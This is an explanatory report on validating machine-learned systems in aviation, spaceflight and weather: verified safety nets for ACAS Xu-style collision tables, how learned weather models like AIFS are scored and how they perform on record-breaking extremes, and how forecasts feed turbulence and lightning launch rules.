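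In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and their code. They ran the networks at every point in each table, about 2.2 million points for the horizontal system and 36.5 million for the vertical one. On average, the horizontal networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% of the points and the vertical networks at 97.77%. The team stored the correct answers for the rest. The horizontal safety net takes up 4.76 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte) and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. The networks account for less than 2 MiB of the vertical safety net.

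The team describes these as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one from the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS X. Compared with the tables that Julian and Kochenderfer reported for the same research systems, which take 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, the safety nets are roughly eight and five times smaller. Even this comparison favours the safety nets, because the original tables hold a score for every advisory, while the safety nets keep only the best advisory at each point. A plain list of the best advisories, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 37 MB for the vertical one, in each case less than the corresponding safety net.

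The design could still be useful in the full system, where the case for compression is stronger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points, whereas each of their horizontal networks covers 53,792. A plain list of that many points would be too big for the 512 MB flight computer they use as a reference. A safety net might fit, but nobody has shown that it does, and they caution that it would be considerably larger than the one they built.

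Dropping the scores also has a drawback. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu uses them to allow for uncertain sensor readings and to combine its advice about several intruders. If the best advisory is a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, a system that stores only those advisories cannot determine which second choice is nearly as good.

The guarantee of 100% agreement applies only at the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point. Neighbouring bearings in the horizontal table are 9 degrees apart, which is about 6,300 feet sideways at a range of 40,000 feet. Damour and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee because it covers all the values inside a box. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee in this way to future work.

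They argue that their check satisfies several of EASA's proposed learning-assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation, because it leaves no points untested. EASA has not endorsed this argument, but it seems sound for the narrow claim that the system reproduces the table. The check does not establish whether the table is safe. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the original ACAS Xu table allowed a near midair collision in about one encounter in 6,800, and a perfect copy would do the same.

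### Proofs about images

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and because a table of correct answers already exists. Neither is true of a camera that has to find a runway. Engineers can write "the intruder is more than 55,948 feet away" as an inequality, but they cannot define a runway or a holding-position sign in pixels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists this problem, "specifiability", among seven major challenges for certification.

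One reply is to prove robustness instead. A verifier can take a photograph that people have labelled and try to show that the network still finds the runway if every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. A successful proof rules out some erratic behaviour, but rain or a different viewing angle changes many pixels by far more than 1%. A network can also be robust and still wrong if it misses a faded runway in the original photograph and in every slight variation of it.

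Engineers can instead define the images through a program that draws the runway as seen from any position. They can then state the property in terms of position, for example that the network's estimate is always within 5 metres of the true position. This is a real specification, but the proof covers only the images that the program can draw, so the engineers still have to show that real photographs resemble those images closely enough.

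For now, the most practical approach is probably to test the camera statistically and use proofs for the software that acts on its measurements. The proof would assume a maximum camera error, which testing can support but not guarantee. The horizontal system's failure with 5% position errors shows how much that assumption matters.

### Proofs about real arithmetic

Solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round them, which can undermine a proof. For example, the solver may make a rounding error and wrongly report that no counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and recalculated if it exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They propose repeating the critical steps in exact arithmetic, or having the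 solver produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

The network on the aircraft may also round numbers differently from the network in the proof. A tiny change in a score can then reverse a close decision, as with the distant glider in the traffic-detector example.

Engineers can account for rounding error by proving that the right advisory wins by a large enough margin. If rounding can change any score by at most 0.001, a margin of more than 0.002 is enough. The proof depends on a reliable limit on the rounding error, which engineers can calculate from the weights and the way the computer does its arithmetic.

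A safety net is simpler to check because its table has a finite number of points. Engineers can run the finished software on the aircraft's own computer at every point and compare its answers with the table's, which also accounts for rounding. On Christensen and colleagues' workstation, the vertical system takes about 46 microseconds per answer, so checking all 36.5 million points would take about 28 minutes. A computer a hundred times slower would need about two days.

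## How are learned weather forecasts validated, and do they hold in record-breaking conditions?

Nobody can prove in advance that a weather forecast is right, but forecasters can check it against the weather that follows. A global model makes several forecasts a day for the whole planet, so a weather service can collect far more test data on a learned model than an aircraft manufacturer can. Almost all of those data come from ordinary weather, though, and people most need a warning when the weather is unlike anything on record.

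### How a learned model makes a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model and a learned one side by side. Both start from an analysis of the current atmosphere, which combines recent observations with an earlier short-range forecast.

The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into cells. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model represents them with approximate formulas tuned to past data.

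The learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses a neural network instead of equations of motion. According to ECMWF, the model's ensemble version starts from wind, temperature and other quantities at 14 levels of the atmosphere, on a grid with points about 31 km apart. The network uses these values to forecast the weather six hours later. It then uses each forecast as input for the next, and 60 steps produce a 15-day forecast.

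Developers trained the network to predict analyses from earlier ones. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2022, and then more recent operational analyses. They did not train it directly on observations. The learned model therefore depends on the physics-based system for both its training data and the starting point for its forecasts, and a weather service that shut down that system would have to replace both.

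*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) calls the physics-based approach deductive, because scientists write the rules and the computer applies them. The learned approach is inductive, because the training algorithm finds the rules in data. Nobody can read those rules from the model's weights, so people have to judge the model mainly by its forecasts.

### Why training can blur a storm

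Many learned models are trained to minimise squared error, which can favour a blurred forecast over a sharp one that puts a storm in the wrong place. Suppose a small storm brings winds of 30 metres per second to one town and leaves the next town calm, but the forecast puts the storm in the second town. The forecast is wrong by 30 in each town, so its total squared error is 900 + 900 = 1,800. A forecast with no storm scores 900. A blurred forecast of 15 metres per second in both towns scores 225 + 225 = 450, the lowest of the three, although neither town gets that wind. If a rocket on a launch pad in either town can withstand only 25 metres per second, the blurred forecast wrongly indicates that it is safe when the storm hits that town.

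The training algorithm is working correctly when it produces such a forecast. If the storm is equally likely to hit either town, a sharp forecast scores 0 half the time and 1,800 the other half, averaging 900, while the blurred one always scores 450. If the storm could hit any of ten towns, the best forecast is a wind of 3 metres per second in all of them. Blurring increases with *lead time*, which is how far ahead the forecast looks, because the storm's position becomes less certain.

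A formula shows the general trade-off. Let s be how much the forecast varies compared with the real weather, and let r be the correlation between them. After removing any constant bias, and measuring in units of the weather's own variance, the mean squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs

The error is smallest when s, the forecast's variability relative to the weather's, equals the correlation r. If the correlation is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast varies only 60% as much as the weather. Making forecast storms more realistic can therefore worsen the score. In this case, giving the forecast realistic variability (s = 1) raises the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, by about 12%.

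NOAA's first learned model, AIGFS, went into service with a known weakness in forecasting tropical cyclone intensity, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. For the July 2026 upgrade, developers trained the model with a measure that separates large weather patterns from small ones, instead of comparing winds point by point. They also replaced the wind's east-west and north-south components with its speed and direction. One advantage is that averaging over possible storm tracks doesn't cancel out the wind speed. If a storm might pass on either side of a town, the wind there might be 30 metres per second from the north or from the south. The components average to zero, but the speed still averages 30. The National Weather Service reports less blurring and better intensity forecasts after the upgrade, which also included further training,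 but its notice gives no figures.

Another remedy is to train an ensemble on a score that rewards realistic spread. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

For the first town, an ensemble with one forecast of 30 and one of 0 scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, whether or not the storm comes. Two blurred forecasts of 15 score 15, which is worse. Each member can therefore contain a sharp storm, and the differences between members represent the uncertainty. ECMWF trained the first version of its learned ensemble on a variant of this score and now uses one that covers several spatial scales.

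### How a weather service approves a model

A weather service tests a new model on past dates, runs it alongside the old one for a period, and compares the two on a *scorecard*.

ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the latest single-forecast version of AIFS covers January to March 2026, with two forecasts a day and lead times of one to ten days. Each coloured box shows whether the new version did better or worse for one quantity, region and lead time. The scores include RMSE, the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal, and how much the forecast varies. A frame marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 95% level. With so many boxes, some frames will appear by chance, so evaluators have to look for consistent patterns.

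Evaluators also have to choose what to compare forecasts against. An analysis covers every grid point but contains errors from the model used to produce it. Weather stations and balloons measure the atmosphere directly but leave large gaps, especially over oceans and the poles. ECMWF scores its models against both.

Running a new model alongside the operational one tests it on current weather and lets users try it. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 before making it operational in February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Even so, the first operational version had a problem with rainfall, which ECMWF corrected in August 2025. The trial for version 2 was much shorter. ECMWF advised users to examine test forecasts only from 14 April 2026 onwards, and it made the new version operational on 12 May.

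| Service | Learned model | Output | In service since | Latest upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | One forecast | February 2025 | Version 2, May 2026 |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | 51 forecasts | July 2025 | Version 2, May 2026 |
| NOAA | AIGFS | One forecast | December 2025 | Version 1.1, July 2026 |
| NOAA | AIGEFS | 31 forecasts | December 2025 | None found |
| NOAA | HGEFS | 31 learned and 31 physics-based forecasts | December 2025 | None found |

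Both services still run their physics-based models. The UK's Met Office is more cautious. According to its *Exploring future forecasting*, it still bases its severe weather warnings on physics-based models, and its scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 separately from operations.

The approval of AIFS version 2 shows how much judgment the process involves. ECMWF was about to upgrade the physics-based IFS, which would change the analyses that AIFS starts from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this distribution shift raised the old AIFS's near-surface temperature errors by up to 20%.

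Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, describe adapting the model using five months of trial data from the new IFS. Using those data alone in the final stage of training didn't work well, so they mixed them with older operational data. On the scorecard, the resulting model had more realistic variability than its predecessor but a slightly worse RMSE, much as the formula predicts. Its temperature errors over parts of the Arctic were 30% larger.

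ECMWF adopted the new version despite its lower scores. Chantry and colleagues consider it more useful, and it clearly beat the old version when both started from the new analyses. That was the relevant comparison because the old analyses were about to be discontinued. The decision looks reasonable, but it wasn't based on a fixed requirement, as it would be for aircraft software, and the published case for it comes from people who worked on the model. ECMWF does present a yearly summary of its verification results to a technical advisory committee, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*.

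### Forecasting the unprecedented

Record-breaking days are too rare to affect overall accuracy scores much, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for those days separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system, with five learned models: Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an operational variant of each, and Fuxi, from a team in Shanghai.

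The team defined a record separately for each quantity, grid cell and calendar month. For example, the August heat record for a cell is the highest of its four daily ERA5 temperature readings in any August from 1979 to 2017. Those years match the training period of most of the models. Any higher August reading in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counts as a record-breaking event. In 2020, the land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

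Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three main learned models forecast wind more accurately. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

The learned models also erred mostly in one direction, forecasting record heat as too cool, record cold as too warm and record winds as too weak. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. If forecasts were capped at a previous record of 38°C, for example, a 39°C day would produce an error of one degree and a 43°C day an error of five. HRES underestimated heat and wind records slightly, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant as the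 margin grew.

The learned models also predicted too few records, so they produced more false safes. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives the correlation between actual records and those forecast two days ahead. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model predicted every record and no false ones.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
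|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Fuxi | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The learned models' forecasts agreed more closely with one another than with the observed weather. For heat, correlations between pairs of models were 0.60 to 0.64. Agreement among three learned models that no record will occur is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among three independent forecasts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share biases from their common training data.

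### Is the problem extrapolation or averaging?

Choosing test cases by what happened can be misleading. A model that predicted record heat every day would do well on a test that included only record-hot days. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also reported errors for all weather and counted false alarms as well as misses. They ran another test on cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

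A model that forecasts the average of the possible outcomes will underestimate the highest ones whether or not it can extrapolate, so an underestimate alone does not show that the model failed to extrapolate. In the two-town example, the blurred forecast is 15 metres per second too low whenever the storm arrives, even if the training data contained hundreds of worse storms.

Two findings suggest that averaging isn't the whole explanation. The learned models were furthest behind at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should blur forecasts least. In earlier work, GraphCast had also beaten physics-based forecasts on more moderate extremes, where blurring should have hurt it too. A failure to extrapolate would fit both findings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test for it directly.

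Neighbouring records aren't independent, because one heatwave can set thousands of them. The team's confidence bands treat them as separate events, so the bands are probably too narrow. Better evidence for the ranking is that it was the same in two years with different Pacific conditions and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when the team scored the operational variants and HRES against the same analyses. GraphCast even had an advantage in 2020, because the version tested that year had trained on data up to 2019.

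The study's main limitation is the age and type of the models it tested. They were all deterministic, meaning that each produced one forecast instead of a range. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who wasn't involved in the study, describes them as an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of two such models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, in May 2026. The study also left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

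### Tests of newer models

A probabilistic model can indicate a chance of a record even if its average forecast is below it. Suppose the record is 38°C and an ensemble of 50 forecasts averages 36.5°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, about eight of the 50 will exceed the record, which implies a 16% chance of breaking it. A single forecast of 36.5°C would not show that chance. This calculation doesn't establish whether the 16% is accurate or what someone should do about it.

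*Beyond the record* (2026) argues against judging learned models by their average forecast. It tests probabilistic models far into the extremes and concludes that the results challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) states its main result in its title. It compares two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and statistically corrected. The corrected ensemble is the more demanding comparison because physics-based models have persistent local errors, such as forecasting temperatures that are too high in a particular valley, and a learned model could beat the raw forecasts just by correcting those errors.

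These papers, both from October 2026, contradict what critics expected. In June, Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke had told Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that they suspected probabilistic models would have similar limits because they learn from the same history. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can fail as a single forecast and succeed as an ensemble. Given the October results, a decision-maker should treat the 2026 *Science Advances* result as good evidence against relying on an older deterministic model for record heat, but as much weaker evidence against relying on a current ensemble.

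The heat paper evaluates surface temperature but not wind, which matters most to a launch or a landing aircraft and for which the older models had the lowest correlations. It also does not establish why the models succeed. It recommends removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them, which would test extrapolation directly.

ECMWF is also developing scorecards for extremes, described in *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026). The scorecards use weather-station readings of rainfall, wind and temperature. Evaluators can define an extreme by how rare it is at each station or by a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is more useful to someone whose equipment fails at a particular wind speed.

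### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

The best evidence for learned models comes from hurricane tracks. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami compared forecasts for 13 named Atlantic storms in 2025. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for NOAA's physics-based GFS (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). The figures were preliminary, came from a small sample, and left out ECMWF's physics-based model, which is usually a stronger competitor than the GFS. But a paper in *Nature* in August 2026 also supports DeepMind's model, finding that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, The Straits Times reports.

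Learned models are usually better at predicting where a hurricane will go than how strong it will be. The large-scale winds that steer a storm show up well on a coarse grid, but its strength depends on a small core that both the grid and the training can blur. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues cited a study that found larger intensity errors in learned models than in operational physics-based ones. NOAA (2025) reports that its hybrid ensemble, which adds learned forecasts to physics-based ones, predicts tracks better than the physics-based ensemble alone but intensity worse.

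DeepMind's model is an exception. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that it beat all other models on both track and intensity over the 2025 Atlantic season, though not for every storm (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). While Hurricane Melissa was still in Category 1, the model helped forecasters predict that the storm would reach Category 5, the highest. In 2026, Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane. The centre had followed the model in predicting that strength from its first advisory, when many physics-based models showed a weaker storm (KSL, *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*).

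NOAA built its learned ensemble on GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, but the intensity results still differ. Evidence about one learned model apparently doesn't apply even to a closely related one, so a weather service has to validate each version it uses.

A ceiling near past extremes could still be consistent with Melissa, which was among the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, because a storm can be unprecedented in Jamaica and still resemble earlier ones in the western Pacific. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar weather elsewhere. They also cite an experiment in which another learned model, FourCastNet, forecast the strongest cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. When validating a model, it is therefore useful to check for comparable events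 in the training data from anywhere in the world, as well as from the place in question.

### Three kinds of realism

A good average score can hide forecasts that no real atmosphere could produce. Ben-Bouallègue distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be realistic:

- *Functional realism* means that the forecast is close to what happened on each occasion. Scores such as RMSE measure it.
- *Structural realism* means that forecasts have the same statistics as the weather over time, including the right average and the right amount of variation.
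- *Physical realism* means that the forecast is compatible with the laws of nature. A forecast of negative rainfall fails immediately.

Ben-Bouallègue calls the check for physical realism *falsification* because it can reject a forecast but cannot show that it is right. A perfect forecast would be realistic in all three ways, so a forecast that fails in any of them must contain an error. But a forecast that obeys every physical law can still be wrong, for example by putting a storm in the wrong country.

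Storm Ciarán struck north-western Europe in November 2023. In a study that Ben-Bouallègue discusses, learned models predicted its track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds. They sometimes also misrepresented the processes that strengthened the storm.

*Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, by ECMWF researchers Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in newer forecasts of storms Eowyn (January 2025) and Amy (October 2025). It examined fronts, where air masses meet, and vorticity, which measures how fast the air is spinning. AIFS captured the storms' tracks and the general shape of the fronts, but it smoothed the sharp changes across the fronts, the tight spinning cores and the local peaks in wind, so it underestimated the most extreme winds. The ensemble version was more realistic but had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

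The team is also checking the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator and well above the ground, the pressure force on moving air nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind that would balance them exactly is the *geostrophic wind*:

geostrophic wind = (g / f) × slope

Here g is gravity, f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation, and the slope is that of a surface of equal pressure. At 50 degrees north, f is about 0.000112 per second. If the surface drops 100 metres over 500 km, the geostrophic wind is about 17.5 metres per second, so a forecast wind of 40 metres per second there would need explaining. The real wind normally differs somewhat from the geostrophic wind, and this difference matters because it is linked to the rising air that helps storms develop. Karmouche and colleagues compared the size of this difference with the geostrophic wind and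 found systematic disagreements between learned and physics-based models, particularly in the stormy middle latitudes.

### Does physical consistency predict accuracy?

Greater physical realism apparently does not guarantee better average scores. AIFS version 2 corrected the previous version's errors in how air rises and sinks in the Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air in the tropics, but Clare and colleagues say this improvement did not translate directly into better scores. Physics-based models follow the equations of atmospheric physics by design, yet learned models often outscore them. Karmouche and colleagues found that AIFS predicted temperature particularly well during long spells of settled winter weather, when physics-based models have persistent biases.

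A model can also pass a physical test and still underestimate dangerous weather. ECMWF's experimental version of AIFS that learns directly from observations reproduced the balance between wind and pressure but underestimated the intensity of hurricanes, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The model's grid points are about 112 km apart, which is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core.

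Physical consistency may matter more in conditions that the training data don't cover, where past scores are weak evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think physical equations are the likely reason HRES did better on records. One test would be to check whether, among many learned models, the more physically consistent ones also forecast records better. Ben-Bouallègue describes the link between physical realism and accuracy as a subject for further research.

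### Building limits in or checking afterwards

Developers can stop a model from producing impossible values or correct them afterwards. Suppose two neighbouring places are both dry, and a network forecasts −0.2 mm of rain for one and 0.2 mm for the other. The two errors cancel in the total, but changing the negative value to zero leaves 0.2 mm of false rain. Over a desert, such corrections add up to a forecast of drizzle where there is none.

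If the limit is part of the network during training, for example as a ReLU on the output, the weights are adjusted with the limit in place, so the network can learn to reduce the remaining 0.2 mm as well. ECMWF added such limits to its ensemble in version 2, and Clare and colleagues say the limits reduced the spurious light rain of version 1. Developers can also add a training penalty for creating or destroying mass or energy, but this only discourages violations, which a limit built into the network can rule out.

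A built-in limit can hide signs of error. If a network starts forecasting negative rain after an upgrade to its input data, engineers can see that something has changed, but a network that cannot produce negative rain may be just as wrong with no visible sign. Developers can keep the limit and still look for errors by recording the values before it applies and checking the finished forecast for violations that the design doesn't prevent.

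Neither method detects the most serious error in a storm, a wind forecast that is physically possible but far too low, such as 20 metres per second when the wind will reach 35. A forecaster has a better chance of noticing this error by comparing the learned forecast with a physics-based one, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that services continue to run both. At ECMWF, however, both models start from the same analysis, so if that analysis misses a developing storm, both forecasts may miss it too.

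## How does a forecast become a go or no-go decision for one vehicle?

A forecast describes the atmosphere, but the person acting on it needs to know how those conditions will affect a particular aircraft or rocket. Someone has to combine the forecast with the vehicle's limits and decide how much risk to accept.

### The same air, different aircraft

Turbulent air is full of eddies, which break into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat. The *eddy dissipation rate* measures how fast this happens. Forecasters use its cube root, which they call EDR. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted EDR as its standard measure of turbulence because it describes the air and not the aircraft, according to *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere* (2026).

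What the people on board feel depends on the aircraft as well. In a simplified model, an upward gust adds a load, in multiples of gravity, of

extra load = (air density × airspeed × lift slope × gust speed) / (2 × weight per unit of wing area)

The lift slope, about 5 for many wings, is how quickly lift grows as the air meets the wing at a steeper angle. In a gust of 5 metres per second, with an air density of 0.9 kg per cubic metre, a light aircraft flying at 55 metres per second with 700 newtons of weight on each square metre of wing gets an extra load of about 0.9 g. In the same gust, an airliner flying at 150 metres per second with 5,500 newtons per square metre gets about 0.3 g. The airliner's response also changes during a flight because it gets lighter as it burns fuel.

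Published thresholds translate EDR into the words pilots use. The table gives some of the thresholds collected in *FAA EDR Performance Standards* (Emanuel, 2014), and the ICAO ranges that Aireon, an aircraft-tracking company, now lists.

| Source of threshold | Aircraft | Moderate from | Severe from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 2001 | Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ICAO, 2007 | Medium | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| US turbulence forecast, version 2.5, 2011 | Medium | 0.31 | 0.54 |
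| Hong Kong Observatory, 2010 | Heavy, at low level | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ICAO ranges listed by Aireon | General | 0.2 | 0.45 |

An EDR of 0.6 was severe under ICAO's 2001 thresholds, moderate under those of 2007, and is now severe again. The same correct EDR forecast from a learned model could therefore lead to a different decision after the thresholds are revised.

A U.S. Army guide converts a single turbulence intensity into its effect on each of four categories of aircraft. "Occasional" turbulence occurs less than a third of the time.

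| Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Light, occasionally moderate | Light | Occasionally light |
| Severe | Moderate, occasionally severe | Moderate | Light, occasionally moderate |
| Extreme | Severe, occasionally extreme | Severe | Moderate, occasionally severe |

Suppose two operators both forbid flight through severe turbulence, and both get a forecast that matches the middle row. The operator of a category I aircraft has to wait or choose another route, while the operator of a category III aircraft can go.

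### Testing a turbulence forecast

Weather models cannot resolve the small eddies that shake an aircraft, so forecasters look for conditions that produce them. One common indicator, the Richardson number, divides the air's stability, which damps vertical motion, by the square of the wind shear, which drives it. With a typical stability of 0.0001 per second squared and a wind that changes by 10 metres per second over 500 metres of height, the Richardson number is 0.25. In the standard theory, turbulence can develop when the number is below 0.25.

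The US forecast, Graphical Turbulence Guidance, computes a weighted sum of several such indicators. It fits the weights to the latest aircraft measurements and pilot reports, as NCAR's *Graphical Turbulence Product (GTG-3)* explains, so it combines physical formulas with a simple kind of learning. The FAA says the system then adjusts the values for light, medium or heavy aircraft. A version for use during flight went live on 30 July 2026. It updates every 15 minutes on a 3 km grid, according to the National Weather Service (2026).

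*Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States* (2026) trains five kinds of classifier to recognise turbulence outside clouds. It compares them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen turbulent case a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. AUC is useful for choosing between models, but it depends only on how they rank the cases. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but an operator who turned back at a 10% chance of turbulence would start flying into air that the model had previously given a 19% chance.

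Data for such tests are plentiful. The Richardson-number study drew on a set of about 248 million automated aircraft reports and calculated its indicators at each report's place and time. But pilots avoid areas where they expect severe turbulence, so it is underrepresented in the reports. The measurements are also imprecise. Airlines calculate EDR in several ways, and for brief peaks Emanuel recommended a standard that would keep 99% of readings within 70% of the expected value, or within 85% for the sharpest spikes. Even within the 70% tolerance, a peak that should read 0.40 could read anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68, which spans ICAO's ranges from light to severe.

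### Fixed rules for lightning

Rockets can trigger lightning that would not otherwise have happened, because a rocket and its hot exhaust form a long conductor that can start a discharge in a strong electric field. Apollo 12 triggered lightning after lift-off in 1969, but the crew recovered and completed their mission. Atlas-Centaur 67 also triggered lightning in 1987. The Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* reports that the strike sent a false message to the engines and that the rocket broke up, along with its Navy satellite. NASA's investigation found that conditions for natural lightning did not exist at the time.

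Developers train lightning models on records of natural lightning, so a model could correctly predict no natural lightning on such a day and still wrongly indicate that the rocket is safe to launch. Two famous strikes are also far too few to train a model on.

US launch operators instead follow the lightning launch commit criteria set out in NASA-STD-4010A (NASA, 2023). The Space Force and the FAA use the same criteria. Here are four of them, simplified and without most of their exceptions.

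| Hazard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recent lightning | Wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path |
| Electric field at the ground | Wait 15 minutes after a reading of 1,000 volts per metre or more within 5 nautical miles |
| Cumulus cloud | Do not fly through one whose top is at −5°C or colder, or within 5 nautical miles of one whose top is at −10°C or colder |
| Thick cloud layer | Do not fly through a layer at least 1.4 km thick if any part of it is between 0°C and −20°C |

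An operator needs "clear and convincing evidence" at launch time that no criterion is violated. Missing data therefore count against launching, and an operator who is unsure which of several criteria applies must apply them all. NASA forbids turning off an instrument to make the conditions appear acceptable. Anyone who proposes a different criterion must show that it is at least as safe.

Fixed rules suit this hazard because crews can check them against measurements and don't have to estimate a very small probability during a countdown. NASA reports that no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since operators began applying the criteria rigorously. This is good evidence that the rules work, but it cannot show whether they are stricter than necessary, because operators don't launch when the rules forbid it.

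The criteria make some allowance for the vehicle. Ice particles in cold cloud can charge a rocket's surface, so a rocket may not pass through cloud at −10°C or colder while flying at 910 metres per second or slower. The rule does not apply if the manufacturer has made the surface conductive enough for the charge to spread, or if the operator shows by test or analysis that any discharge would be harmless.

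### Limits that belong to one rocket

Wind limits depend much more on the vehicle. In *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, Roeder and McNamara separate the lightning criteria from "user" criteria, which belong to a particular launch customer. The Space Shuttle had its own surface-wind limits, which NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* defined at a height of 60 feet.

The limits can also change between stages of one mission. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon, the wind limit for moving the rocket to the pad was about 40 knots, but crews could not begin fuelling in sustained winds above 37 knots, according to Central Florida Public Media's *How the US Space Force forecasts weather for rocket launches* (2026).

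The rules for moving Artemis II also used probabilities. Crews had to keep the rocket indoors if the chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles was above 10% or the chance of hail was above 5%. A machine learning forecast could supply these probabilities directly, whereas at launch it can only help people anticipate what the instruments will show.

The weather forecast before the launch attempt gave an 80% chance of favourable conditions. This is the chance that the weather will satisfy the launch rules, which is different from the chance that a rocket launched in that weather will survive.

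### Learned lightning forecasts at Cape Canaveral

The Space Force's 45th Weather Squadron forecasts for Cape Canaveral and NASA's neighbouring Kennedy Space Center. The squadron supported 109 launches in the year to September 2025, according to Jones's *Record Launch Year Propels 45th Weather Squadron to Top Honors*. Researchers have built several learned models to help it predict natural lightning.

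Saul, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Atmospheric Meteorological Effects on Forecasting Daily Lightning Occurrence at Cape Canaveral*, used measurements from 334 weather-balloon launches between 2012 and 2021. Their best neural network reached an F1 score of 0.79, or 0.66 without 13 wind-related measurements. F1 combines *precision*, the share of lightning forecasts that prove correct, with *recall*, the share of lightning days that the model forecasts:

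F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing, which scored 0.47, is an easy baseline to beat. If the guesses predicted lightning about as often as it occurred, lightning struck on about 47% of the days. Forecasting lightning every day would then give a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.64. The version without wind data scored barely higher than that.

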